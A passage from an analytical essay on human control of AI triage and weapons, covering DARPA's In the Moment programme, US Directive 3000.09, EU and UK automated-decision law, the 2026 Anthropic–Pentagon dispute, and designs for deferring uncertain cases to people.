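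DARPA's colonel would satisfy part of the tracking condition by tuning the software to divide scarce blood roughly as she would. But even software that matches her attitudes perfectly can fail the condition, because if she unfairly favours her own unit, it will respond to a reason that ought not to count. Her profile, like any made in advance, will also miss a change in her priorities unless somebody gives the software new guidance.

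Tracing is harder to satisfy by tuning. After answering a few hundred questions, the colonel has given the software plenty of information about herself but learned little about how it works. She might never discover that it sends everyone who can walk to the back. To take responsibility fairly, she would need to study its mistakes, try it on unusual cases and be free to refuse it or limit its use.

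Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that both conditions face a further problem in difficult decisions, when the reasons do not favour a single option. He distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. A person is *accountable* if others may fairly blame her, *answerable* if she is the one who can explain the decision, and responsible in the sense of *attributability* if the decision expresses her own values.

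The two units of blood could go to one man or to two women. If a medic chooses the man, she can explain why, and her choice expresses a commitment even though another medic might have chosen the women. If untuned software chooses him, nobody has made that commitment. Tuning partly answers this objection, since the software would follow the colonel's known leanings. However, she revealed them in simulated cases and might have chosen differently with these three people in front of her.

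A commander can have meaningful control over a system that acts without human intervention, but only for the kinds of cases she has examined and in conditions she foresaw. An alignment score measures little of what she has examined or foreseen.

### Whose values should set the order of treatment?

*Meaningful human control* also leaves open whose reasons the system should follow. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of doctors' attitudes to decision support, raises the same question. The question matters for In the Moment because two of the attributes that McVay and colleagues measured, merit focus and affiliation focus, let a patient's conduct or unit affect his place in the queue.

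A medic is not free to choose some of these priorities. Article 12 of the *1949 Geneva Convention I*, the treaty on wounded soldiers, allows "only urgent medical reasons" to determine who is treated first. A medic who treats a lightly wounded comrade before a badly wounded bomber departs from that principle, and so does software that copies her choice. The British trial dealt with a subtler case, in which patients had comparable injuries. Urgency does not determine which of them to treat first, so if both belong to the same army, a medic needs another way to choose.

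Experts' opinions do not settle which way of deciding is fair. Suppose that 60% of medics would treat someone from their own unit before an equally injured stranger. If chance determines which medic is on duty, the stranger waits 60% of the time. Software that followed the majority would make him wait every time. It could instead choose at random in the same proportions as the medics, but he would still wait more often than if a coin toss decided.

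Vague instructions can also leave a choice of values to the model. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, the prompt for high utilitarianism defines the goal as the greatest good for the greatest number. The prompt for low utilitarianism specifies only "a low utilitarianism approach", with no explanation of what should replace that goal. The model might treat people in order of arrival, or put the worst injured first whatever their chances of survival. Its training would then influence a decision that the colonel believed she had made.

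However, a medic in the loop has values too, and perhaps nobody knows what they are. She may favour her own unit for years without noticing. A software setting is written down, so an auditor can find it and a medical service can forbid it. Lee and colleagues suggest building some ethical limits into a system as rules that it cannot override, while letting it adapt in other respects. Such rules could keep merit and affiliation out of the ranking. This is an advantage of software if the hospital publishes the settings and patients or their representatives have some say in them.

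### Dignity and a hearing

Some people object to machines making life-and-death decisions, however well the machines make them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list this among the main objections to autonomous weapons and note that the Holy See has endorsed it. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom told the United Nations in a submission on military AI that the use of force needs human emotion, analysis and judgement, and warned of "digital dehumanisation". On this view, anyone who takes a life should at least recognise what they are taking, which a machine cannot do.

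This argument is weaker for triage, because the software is meant to save people. A dying patient might reasonably prefer a good decision by a machine to a bad one by a person. But triage software also decides who will not get blood, and a patient who is refused it may care that a person understood what the refusal meant. Lee and colleagues report research suggesting that patients accept automation more readily for repetitive, mechanical tasks than for those that need empathy.

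Dignity also gives people a reason to want a hearing. A casualty may know something that no sensor has recorded, such as an allergy or a pain that started before the explosion, or may ask the soldiers to treat his friend first. Software that accepts speech could take account of what he says. But he might also want to argue that the rule itself is unfair, and for that he needs someone with the power to make an exception.

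Having a person in the loop does not guarantee such a hearing. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, software flagged applications as likely to be wrong or fraudulent, and officials then reviewed them. The software did not show the officials why it had flagged a family, so parents had trouble finding out what they needed to answer. People whose benefits are at stake usually have time for a proper appeal, but at the outpost there may be 45 seconds for each casualty. Most of them could be heard only in a review afterwards, which would be too late for those who had died.

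### What critics told DARPA

In the Moment drew criticism as soon as DARPA announced it. The Washington Post reported in March 2022 that the programme was "raising red flags from some experts and ethicists", according to a summary reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation in *The military wants AI to replace human decision-making in battle* (2022). The article began with the 2021 bombing of Kabul airport, which killed 183 people. DARPA argued that removing human biases might save lives, according to the extract in Journal of Cyber Policy's *From WaPo*.

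In the Moment measures people's leanings in order to copy them, so it may copy their biases too. Favouring one's own unit, for example, is a bias by most definitions. The software might still avoid errors that stressed medics make, because it does not panic or get tired.

Matt Turek, then the programme's manager, made a better argument to the Post, which was that software could take account of local hospitals' resources and the number of medical staff nearby. Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical triage AI program may be used by US military* quotes him as saying that this "wouldn't fit within the brain of a single human decision-maker". The software could still copy a medic's values, by applying her priorities to more information than she has. But the extra information also makes the software harder for her to supervise. If it sends a badly hurt man to a distant hospital, she may not be able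 to tell whether the nearer one is full or the software has made a mistake.

The law professor Sara Gerke told Proto that people should be able to understand how a model reaches its decisions when one patient may have to die so that another can live. Turek acknowledged that the project raised "cross-disciplinary challenges" and said its teams could publish their research without restriction. Publication lets outsiders check the methods, but it would not explain a particular decision to a medic. Kitware's software gives a partial explanation by rating each option on named attributes, although the reasons behind the ratings may remain obscure. Lee and colleagues note that people often demand full transparency from algorithms while tolerating unclear decisions by humans. Still, others can question a surgeon about her instincts, even though she may not be able to explain them.

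French, who advises US defence and intelligence agencies, doubts that usable AI triage is close or that it would spare medics the *moral injury* of taking part in decisions they feel were wrong. Medics might still wonder whether they should have overruled the AI, and survivors can feel guilty even when they had no alternative. In AI and Faith's *War and Technology*, a shorter version of the chapter, French calls it unacceptable for armed forces to buy systems that lock people out of the loop, but welcomes DARPA's growing use of ethical and legal reviews.

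DARPA has responded mainly by putting such reviews inside the programme. The summary of its 2024 podcast describes the aim as AI that "we're willing to trust" without being foolish to do so. The programme's experiments test whether people are willing to trust the AI much more directly than whether they would be foolish to. A medic's willingness to delegate does not show that she has noticed a flawed rule or could answer for its results.

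In Britain, Lee and colleagues are taking a different approach with ATRACT, a drone that would find wounded soldiers, measure their vital signs and help a medic set priorities. The medic would make the final decision. The team has not yet tested the complete system, and it expects later triage drones to be more autonomous. ATRACT would preserve most of what critics of In the Moment want to keep, as long as the medic is conscious. The medical teams at the command post would also receive the drone's readings and would decide if she could not.

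## What do laws and military rules require?

Few binding rules require a person to approve every decision a machine makes. Most set a weaker condition. For example, they may require that someone can stop the machine, that officials examine it before use, or that a person affected by a decision can ask for a human review afterwards. The American rule on autonomous weapons is often mistaken for one that requires a person to approve every decision.

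### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The US military's main rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It is internal policy rather than an act of Congress, so the department can change it. It covers only weapons, so it does not apply to unarmed vehicles or to software that ranks casualties. It also excludes mines and cyber tools.

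The directive classifies a weapon by who selects its targets. An *autonomous weapon system* can select and attack targets on its own once someone has activated it. This category includes *operator-supervised*, or human-on-the-loop, weapons, whose attacks an operator can stop before the damage becomes unacceptable. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find and rank potential targets for the operator, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target.

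A "specific" group means something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, not all tanks of a given model. Suppose jamming cuts off a drone in the last kilometre of its flight. The drone is semi-autonomous if it continues towards the tank its pilot chose, but autonomous if its software lets it attack any tank of that model it comes across. Nobody is controlling the drone in either case, so the classification depends on what the pilot decided before losing contact.

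The category names can give the wrong idea of how much control an operator has. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous because an operator picked the target, even though it may be impossible to call back after launch. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon sounds more independent, but its operator can stop it.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Designers of both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. The paper came out before the 2023 reissue, which did not change either point. Readers often take the quoted wording to require a human in the loop, but if an operator had to approve every shot,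 no weapon could meet the directive's definition of an autonomous one, and there would be no need for a procedure to review them.

The judgment can concern the weapon's use as a whole rather than each shot. The US government told the United Nations in 2018 that no single level of judgment suits every situation and that judgment does not have to mean manual control. For example, an officer who checks that no friendly aircraft are near and then lets a ship's close-in gun fire automatically for an hour has exercised judgment over the use of force.

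Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the phrase recognises the value of human judgment, but criticises the department for missing a chance to clear up ambiguities left over from 2012. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that the phrase has been central to the American position at the UN, so changing it would have been very significant. A rule that covers both a close-in gun and a drone hunting vehicles near a village needs some flexibility. But an officer who disagrees with a design has little to appeal to in the word "appropriate".

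Other parts of the directive are more exact. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and an area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. For example, if an officer sends a drone to destroy radars in a certain valley within thirty minutes, it must stop searching when the time runs out unless the operator extends it. If jamming blocks the request for more time, the drone must still stop. This limit works without a connection, whereas supervision requires one. Operators must also have a display they can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

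### Approving the weapon instead of the shot

The directive requires human approval of the weapon itself. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree before formal development starts. Before the military fields the weapon, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must agree again, along with the under secretary for acquisition.

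At the first review, officials check that the design allows for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that there are plans for realistic tests. At the second, they look for evidence that the weapon, its displays and its operators' training work as intended. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. If developers later change the algorithms, targets or intended surroundings so much that the weapon no longer matches what the officials approved, it needs both reviews again.

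The main exemption from this process is for operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select only *materiel* targets, meaning equipment rather than people. Close-in guns and Patriot batteries defending a base against missiles both qualify. However, the exemption depends on what the weapon is meant to hit, which may differ from what it does hit. In 2003, a Patriot misidentified a British aircraft as a missile and killed the two airmen aboard. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but not the requirement to allow for human judgment.

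The review had little effect in its early years. In 2019 the department said no weapon had yet needed one. An interviewee told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that developers had not necessarily known whom to approach, and that the 2023 version set up the process. Michael Horowitz, who led the reissue, called its changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements".

Officials told a congressional watchdog that some AI weapons and other projects do not always closely follow the department's broader guidelines on AI. Eisner (2026) reported the watchdog's October 2026 findings in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. This does not show that anyone has broken Directive 3000.09, but it is a reason not to treat a written safeguard as proof of what happens in practice.

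### Attempts to rewrite the rule in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The deadline was 3 September, but nearly two weeks later *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still cited the 2023 version as the department's rule.

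The White House memorandum requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. This definition does not require a person to approve anything. Having an officer watch a screen would meet it, and having one read the previous night's log and change a setting arguably would too. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for ensuring that AI is used lawfully.

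The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed stricter rules. According to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the committee's draft of the annual defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the review process into law. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control if it failed. The military would also have to record how the weapon selected its targets, and keep a register of failures and near misses. In *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, NOTUS objects that the bill still does not specify what human judgment would look like.

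Even so, those conditions amount to a human-on-the-loop rule, which the current directive does not impose. They would be hard to apply to a drone that has lost its connection, because nobody can supervise it. The military could program such a drone to break off its attack, but then an enemy could defeat it with a jammer.

The committee finished its draft in June. The House committee's version was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon. The question was still open on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong limits in the bill. The June draft would give much of the testing work to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds, so the office might have too few staff to do the checks the law would require.

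Neither text deals fully with software that recommends targets to people. At a congressional hearing in September, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", because the person pressing it may lack the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. Oliverio reports that witnesses worried about software that shapes a decision while leaving a person formally responsible for it. A weapon used this way formally counts as semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target, so it avoids the senior review. CSIS discusses treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would bring the recommending software within the rule.

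### Anthropic and the Pentagon

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI to the Pentagon must accept "any lawful use" of it, which could include fully autonomous weapons because no law bans them. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models for such weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Liang describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as unprecedented coercion of a major American technology company. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence work, and Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

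Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon answered that the law and the chain of command, not a supplier, should determine how the military uses its tools.

The Pentagon's argument has some force, since an elected government, unlike a company, answers to voters. But "any lawful use" rules out only what the law forbids, and American law does not forbid autonomous weapons. The department's policy, Directive 3000.09, allows them after a review, and the department can rewrite it. If the directive had required a human in the loop, Anthropic's restriction on weapons would have added little to it.

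Amodei also used a narrower definition of autonomous weapons than the directive does. He meant weapons that take people out of the loop entirely, while the directive also includes weapons supervised by an operator. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions and complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A contract that banned these weapons without defining them could leave both sides believing they had got the terms they wanted.

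The June memorandum supports the Pentagon's position. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to waivers of up to a year, and to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which the forces depend. These terms give the power to stop a military AI system to commanders rather than the company that built it. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, describe the contract rule as largely a response to the Anthropic case.

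### Nuclear weapons and the UN talks

Nuclear launch is the clearest case of a human-in-the-loop rule. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and China's President Xi agreed that humans should keep control of that decision. Both are political commitments, which a later government could abandon. The Senate committee's draft would ban the use of AI for the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

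The case for requiring human approval of nuclear launches is strong because a mistaken launch could kill millions of people and start a war that nobody can undo. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a president has only minutes to decide, but that is still much longer than a ship's crew has. The word "informing" in the 2022 commitment is important because a president who approves a launch after software has reported an attack that isn't happening is in the loop, but has no independent way of knowing that the report is false.

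No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. An expert group had until the convention's review conference, due in November 2026, to propose elements of an agreement. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Even an agreed treaty would not bind anyone until enough governments had ratified it. For now, the ordinary laws of war apply, whether or not a machine picks the target. They require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid excessive harm to civilians.

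### Europe's rules for civilian decisions

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI, which include triaging emergency patients. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The hospital or other organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

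The Act mostly requires supervision, and the amount depends on the risks and on how autonomous the system is. A medic would not have to approve each place in the queue. The Act requires something closer to approval only for software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities.

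Article 14 also says that overseers should be able to stay aware of their own automation bias. In experiments, people rarely catch a machine's errors, which suggests that awareness alone will not be enough. The requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as emergency triage, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

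An older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is stricter in one respect. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

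In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off whatever the software proposes. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it a low score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a hospital whose medics almost always accept the software's ranking, even if a medic has to confirm each decision.

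Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by software alone, as long as they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", even if a person signs it as a formality. The change moves human involvement from before the decision to after it. A later review can put right most of the damage from a refused loan, but it is less useful to a casualty who didn't get the blood they needed.

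Britain kept the tighter limits for sensitive data, including health data. Under both British and EU law, software alone can make a significant decision from such data only with the person's explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest with a basis in law. Other parts of the GDPR let doctors process data to save the life of a patient who cannot consent, but Article 22 has no such exception for automated decisions. A hospital that wanted software to rank unconscious patients without human involvement would therefore need a law that allowed it.

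### A diagnosis without a doctor and a taxi without a driver

Regulators have nevertheless approved systems that decide alone. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. It was the first device of its kind to give a screening decision that no clinician has to interpret. It refers the patient to an eye specialist if it detects more than mild disease, and otherwise gives an instruction to return in a year.

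The FDA relied on a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified 87.4% of patients who had the disease and 89.5% of those who did not. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 200 of whom have the disease. The software would refer about 175 of the 200, along with 84 healthy people, and miss 25. A specialist will examine everyone it refers and discover the false alarms, but nobody re-examines the 25 for a year. No person takes part in the software's decision, though people still check one of its two kinds of error. Even with the missed cases, the screening may be an improvement, since many people with diabetes never get their eyes examined.

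In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission allowed two companies, Waymo and Cruise, to charge for rides in driverless cars throughout San Francisco at any hour. Remote staff could talk to passengers and help a car that had trouble, but nobody sat at the wheel to brake. That October, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. A driver would probably have realised that she was under the car. Three weeks after the crash, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits but not Waymo's. It said that Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology.

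In both cases, regulators required evidence before giving permission and kept the power to withdraw that permission later, instead of requiring approval of each decision. The power to withdraw permission is less effective if the company controls the evidence, as Cruise did with its recordings of the crash.

### What each rule asks of people

The table compares these rules. "Review" means an examination of the system before use, or of a decision afterwards.

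| Rule | Must a person approve each decision? | Must someone be able to supervise or stop it? | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, for autonomous weapons | No | Operators need a way to switch functions off, but not to override every attack | Senior officials before development and fielding, with exemptions |
| US nuclear commitment of 2022 | Yes | Yes | None specified |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Only for identifying people at a distance | Yes | Assessment before sale, under other articles |
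| GDPR, Article 22 | A person must be meaningfully involved, unless an exception applies | No separate rule | By a person, on request, for most exceptions |
| Britain's 2025 Act | Only for sensitive data, with exceptions | No separate rule | By a person, on request |
| FDA authorisation of IDx-DR | No | No | Trial before sale; a specialist sees referred patients |
| California's driverless taxis | No | Remote staff, who do not drive | Permits that the state can suspend |

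Companies also write their own rules. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) in THE Journal, an education technology magazine. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

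Microsoft's code puts the person first, but a model that follows it could still be allowed under DARPA's In the Moment clause, which excluded software that relies on a person. The model can accept shutdown and still make every decision by itself until somebody shuts it down. The code and the clause would conflict when the model's rules required it to stop and ask a person about a difficult decision, because Microsoft's code would have it fail the task if nobody answered.

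### Does excluding people break these rules?

These rules do not prevent DARPA from excluding people while it tests triage software on simulated casualties. No real patient is subject to a decision, so Article 22 would not apply even in Europe. The EU AI Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. The FDA could judge IDx-DR only from results that no clinician had corrected.

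Weapons are a partial exception. Directive 3000.09 covers their design and testing, but the first senior review comes only with formal development, after most of the early research. A second review comes before fielding, which excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A DARPA project could therefore test targeting software without human help. In the second review, however, the reviewers must see a demonstration that the displays and training let operators exercise judgment, so a weapon tested only without operators would fail.

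The rules for operational use depend on where the software works and what it decides. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to triage software used by an American military medic, because the software is not a weapon, but the department's ethical principles for AI do, because they also cover non-combat uses. They require staff to exercise appropriate judgment, remain responsible, and be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Software that a person can stop but doesn't have to approve would satisfy both these principles and DARPA's clause. The department would still have to decide who could switch it off once the medic was unconscious, and follow the Geneva Convention's rule on the order of treatment, which binds the army whether a person or software ranks the patients.

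A civilian hospital would face more legal requirements. US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device if they can review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely mainly on them. Triage software that worked off the loop could not meet that condition. It would not be banned, but its maker would need to satisfy the FDA, as the maker of IDx-DR did. In the EU, the hospital would need a legal basis for automated decisions about health, and from December 2027 it would also need people able to oversee the system. A design with nobody watching would be hard to defend there. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a European army could use software that a civilian hospital could not.

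For the use of force, by contrast, Directive 3000.09 classes a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets without an operator. Such a weapon needs the two senior reviews, which it could pass, unless it fits an exemption or gets a waiver. The Senate committee's draft would go further and forbid a weapon that nobody could supervise. The United States has already promised to keep a person in the loop for nuclear launch.

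## Which designs lie between approving every decision and approving none?

Where the law allows, designers can keep people involved in several ways without having them approve every decision. People have tended to prefer such arrangements to full automation. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) asked Americans how much of each of 100 tasks they would hand to AI. Respondents did not prefer full automation overall for any task, and they most often chose to have a person lead while the AI helped. The survey had only about ten answers per task. It also predates today's AI, so people may now be willing to hand over more.

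### Deferral and Chow's rule

In a system that uses deferral, the software decides most cases and hands the rest to a person. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), the engineer C. K. Chow showed that a machine reading printed characters should leave a letter for a person to identify whenever the machine's chance of misreading it is above a fixed threshold. The threshold depends on how much worse an error is than a handover.

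In plain form, the software should act alone when its chance of being wrong, multiplied by the cost of an error, is less than the cost of asking. Asking takes time, and the person may also get the answer wrong. If *e* is the software's chance of error in this case, *L* the cost of an error, *h* the person's error rate and *d* the cost of the delay, the software acts alone when

eL < d + hL.

Suppose a wrong assessment of a casualty does 100 units of harm, the medic is wrong 5% of the time, and the delay in asking her does 8 units. Asking her then does 13 units of harm on average, 8 from the delay and 5 from her errors, so the software should act alone whenever its chance of error is below 13%. Because of the delay, it should decide some cases itself even though she would judge them better.

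The threshold changes with the person and the situation. An error costs 100 in every row below.

| Who would answer | Cost of delay | Person's error rate | Software acts alone below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surgeon, when nothing is urgent | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| The medic, after a short wait | 8 | 5% | 13% |
| The medic, while she is stopping a haemorrhage | 40 | 5% | 45% |
| A soldier with little training | 8 | 40% | 48% |

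Software that refers only uncertain cases to a person can do better than software that refers every case or none. Suppose the software has a 2% chance of error on thirty of the forty casualties at the outpost and a 30% chance on the other ten. The expected loss is 360 if it decides all forty alone, 520 if it asks the medic about all of them, and 190 if it asks only about the uncertain ten. The break-even rule compares a reviewer's corrections with the reviewer's mistakes across many decisions, while Chow's rule makes a similar comparison for each case.

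Chow's rule was for recognising letters, which have right answers, unlike the decisions that DARPA calls difficult. A designer could adapt the rule by replacing the chance of error with the chance that a particular surgeon would have chosen differently. The software could then use the rule to determine when to ask her, but not whether her answer was better.

### When software misjudges its own chance of error

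The rule needs an accurate estimate of *e*. If the software reports a 5% chance of error in cases where it is wrong 30% of the time, it will act alone with an expected loss of 30, compared with 13 if it had asked. Testers can correct the estimate by counting the mistakes in cases where the software reported 5%. This correction doesn't help if the software reports 5% for easy and hard cases alike, because no threshold can separate them.

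The problem is worse with unfamiliar cases. If software sends every casualty who can walk to the back of the queue, it may do so with high confidence for all ten who have internal injuries and refer none of them to a person. A correction based on past cases would miss this if few of those cases involved such injuries.

Language models can often estimate their chance of error, but training affects how well they do it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the probabilities GPT-4 gave its multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy before the last stage of training, and matched it less closely afterwards. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the way developers score models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores best by always guessing.

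OpenAI illustrated the problem by testing two of its models on a set of factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and declined 1%, while GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. o4-mini was slightly more accurate, but if each error costs 100 and asking costs 13, a hundred questions would cost about 7,500 with o4-mini and 3,300 with GPT-5-thinking-mini.

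Kalai and colleagues suggest telling models the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, a model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure, which is Chow's rule applied to exam scoring. In triage tests by Yamin and colleagues in 2026, some capable models adjusted their advice closely to the stated penalty for missing an emergency, which suggests that they can follow such instructions.

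Training a model to reason more does not necessarily make it better at asking for help when it should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave 20 models questions that had no answer or left out necessary information. Extra training in reasoning made the models worse at declining such questions, by 24% on average. Newer models may do better, but a hospital would still have to test whether its own software asks for help in the right cases.

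### Learning whom to trust with which case

The calculation above assumes the medic has the same error rate in every case, but cases that are hard for the software may also be hard for her. If she is wrong in 20% of the cases she receives, the expected loss from asking her is 28 instead of 13, and the software should decide more of those cases itself.

*Learning-to-defer* methods use past decisions to estimate which cases a person is likely to decide better than the software. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, trained software to account for the accuracy and biases of whoever would receive the case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treated "ask the expert" as one more answer that the software could learn to give. Training the software to decide cases and to defer them at the same time lets it concentrate on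 the cases it will keep.

These methods need records of what people decided in many similar cases, and the records become less useful when a new medic takes over. A rule that considers each case separately can also send her fifteen cases at once. The harm from delay grows with each case waiting, so the software should raise its threshold for referring cases to her as the queue grows.

In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) study the reverse arrangement, in which a person chooses which cases to hand over and does not review the results. She can choose only by what she observes, so she treats cases that look alike to her the same way. In their example, people never use a flight-booking agent for business trips, so its designer should train it to book personal trips well, even if it becomes worse at business ones.

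The same could happen in triage. Suppose half the casualties have chest injuries, which the medic assesses correctly 92% of the time, and half have limb injuries, which she assesses correctly 70% of the time.

| | Chest injuries | Limb injuries | Software alone | Medic keeps chests and hands over limbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software A | 90% | 80% | 85% | 86% |
| Software B | 60% | 90% | 75% | 91% |

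Software A does better in a test without people, but the medic and her patients would be better off with software B. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the gap between the best stand-alone machine and the best one for a team can be arbitrarily large. They also show that finding the best design is computationally hard in general. A designer can repeatedly retrain the software on the cases people hand over, which often works well but may not produce the best design.

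### Sharing out mammograms

Many European programmes have two radiologists read every screening mammogram, although most of the women are healthy. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which included more than 105,000 women, AI gave each examination in one group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores and any areas the AI had marked as suspicious.

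The AI group needed 44% fewer readings than the group with ordinary double reading (61,248 compared with 109,692). Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while false alarms hardly increased. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, which met the trial's standard for being no worse.

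A radiologist still read every image, so the trial did not test AI that clears women by itself. The trial also cannot separate the benefit of having two readers check high-risk images from the benefit of the marks on the screen.

In *Combining the Strengths of Radiologists and AI for Breast Cancer Screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) used past German mammograms to test software that decided the cases it could classify with high confidence and referred the rest to a radiologist. In one setting, the software decided 63% of cases alone, and the combination caught 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than a radiologist alone, with slightly fewer false alarms. The decisions did not affect any patient's care, and radiologists might read differently if they knew they were receiving only the uncertain cases.

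AI can also check a person's decision. In a German study of about 463,000 women, published in 2025, software warned radiologists if they called an image normal that the software had rated highly suspicious. After these warnings, 204 women were diagnosed with cancers that the first reading had missed. The study also compared screening with the software to ordinary screening, but radiologists chose when to use the software, so that comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give.

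### A veto with a time limit

A time-limited veto, level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, lets software act unless somebody objects in time. The software cannot distinguish agreement from inattention. When it announces that it will send soldiers to casualty 17, they leave whether the medic agrees, is busy with a tourniquet or is unconscious. If a proper review takes her 45 seconds, a 20-second limit lets her stop only obvious mistakes, and when four announcements arrive together she has five seconds for each.

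The designer also has to decide what the system should do when nobody responds. Since 2014, many US F-16 fighters have carried software that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. The pilot can override the software, but it acts without approval because a pilot diving towards the ground may have blacked out. In 2016 it saved a trainee who had lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona.

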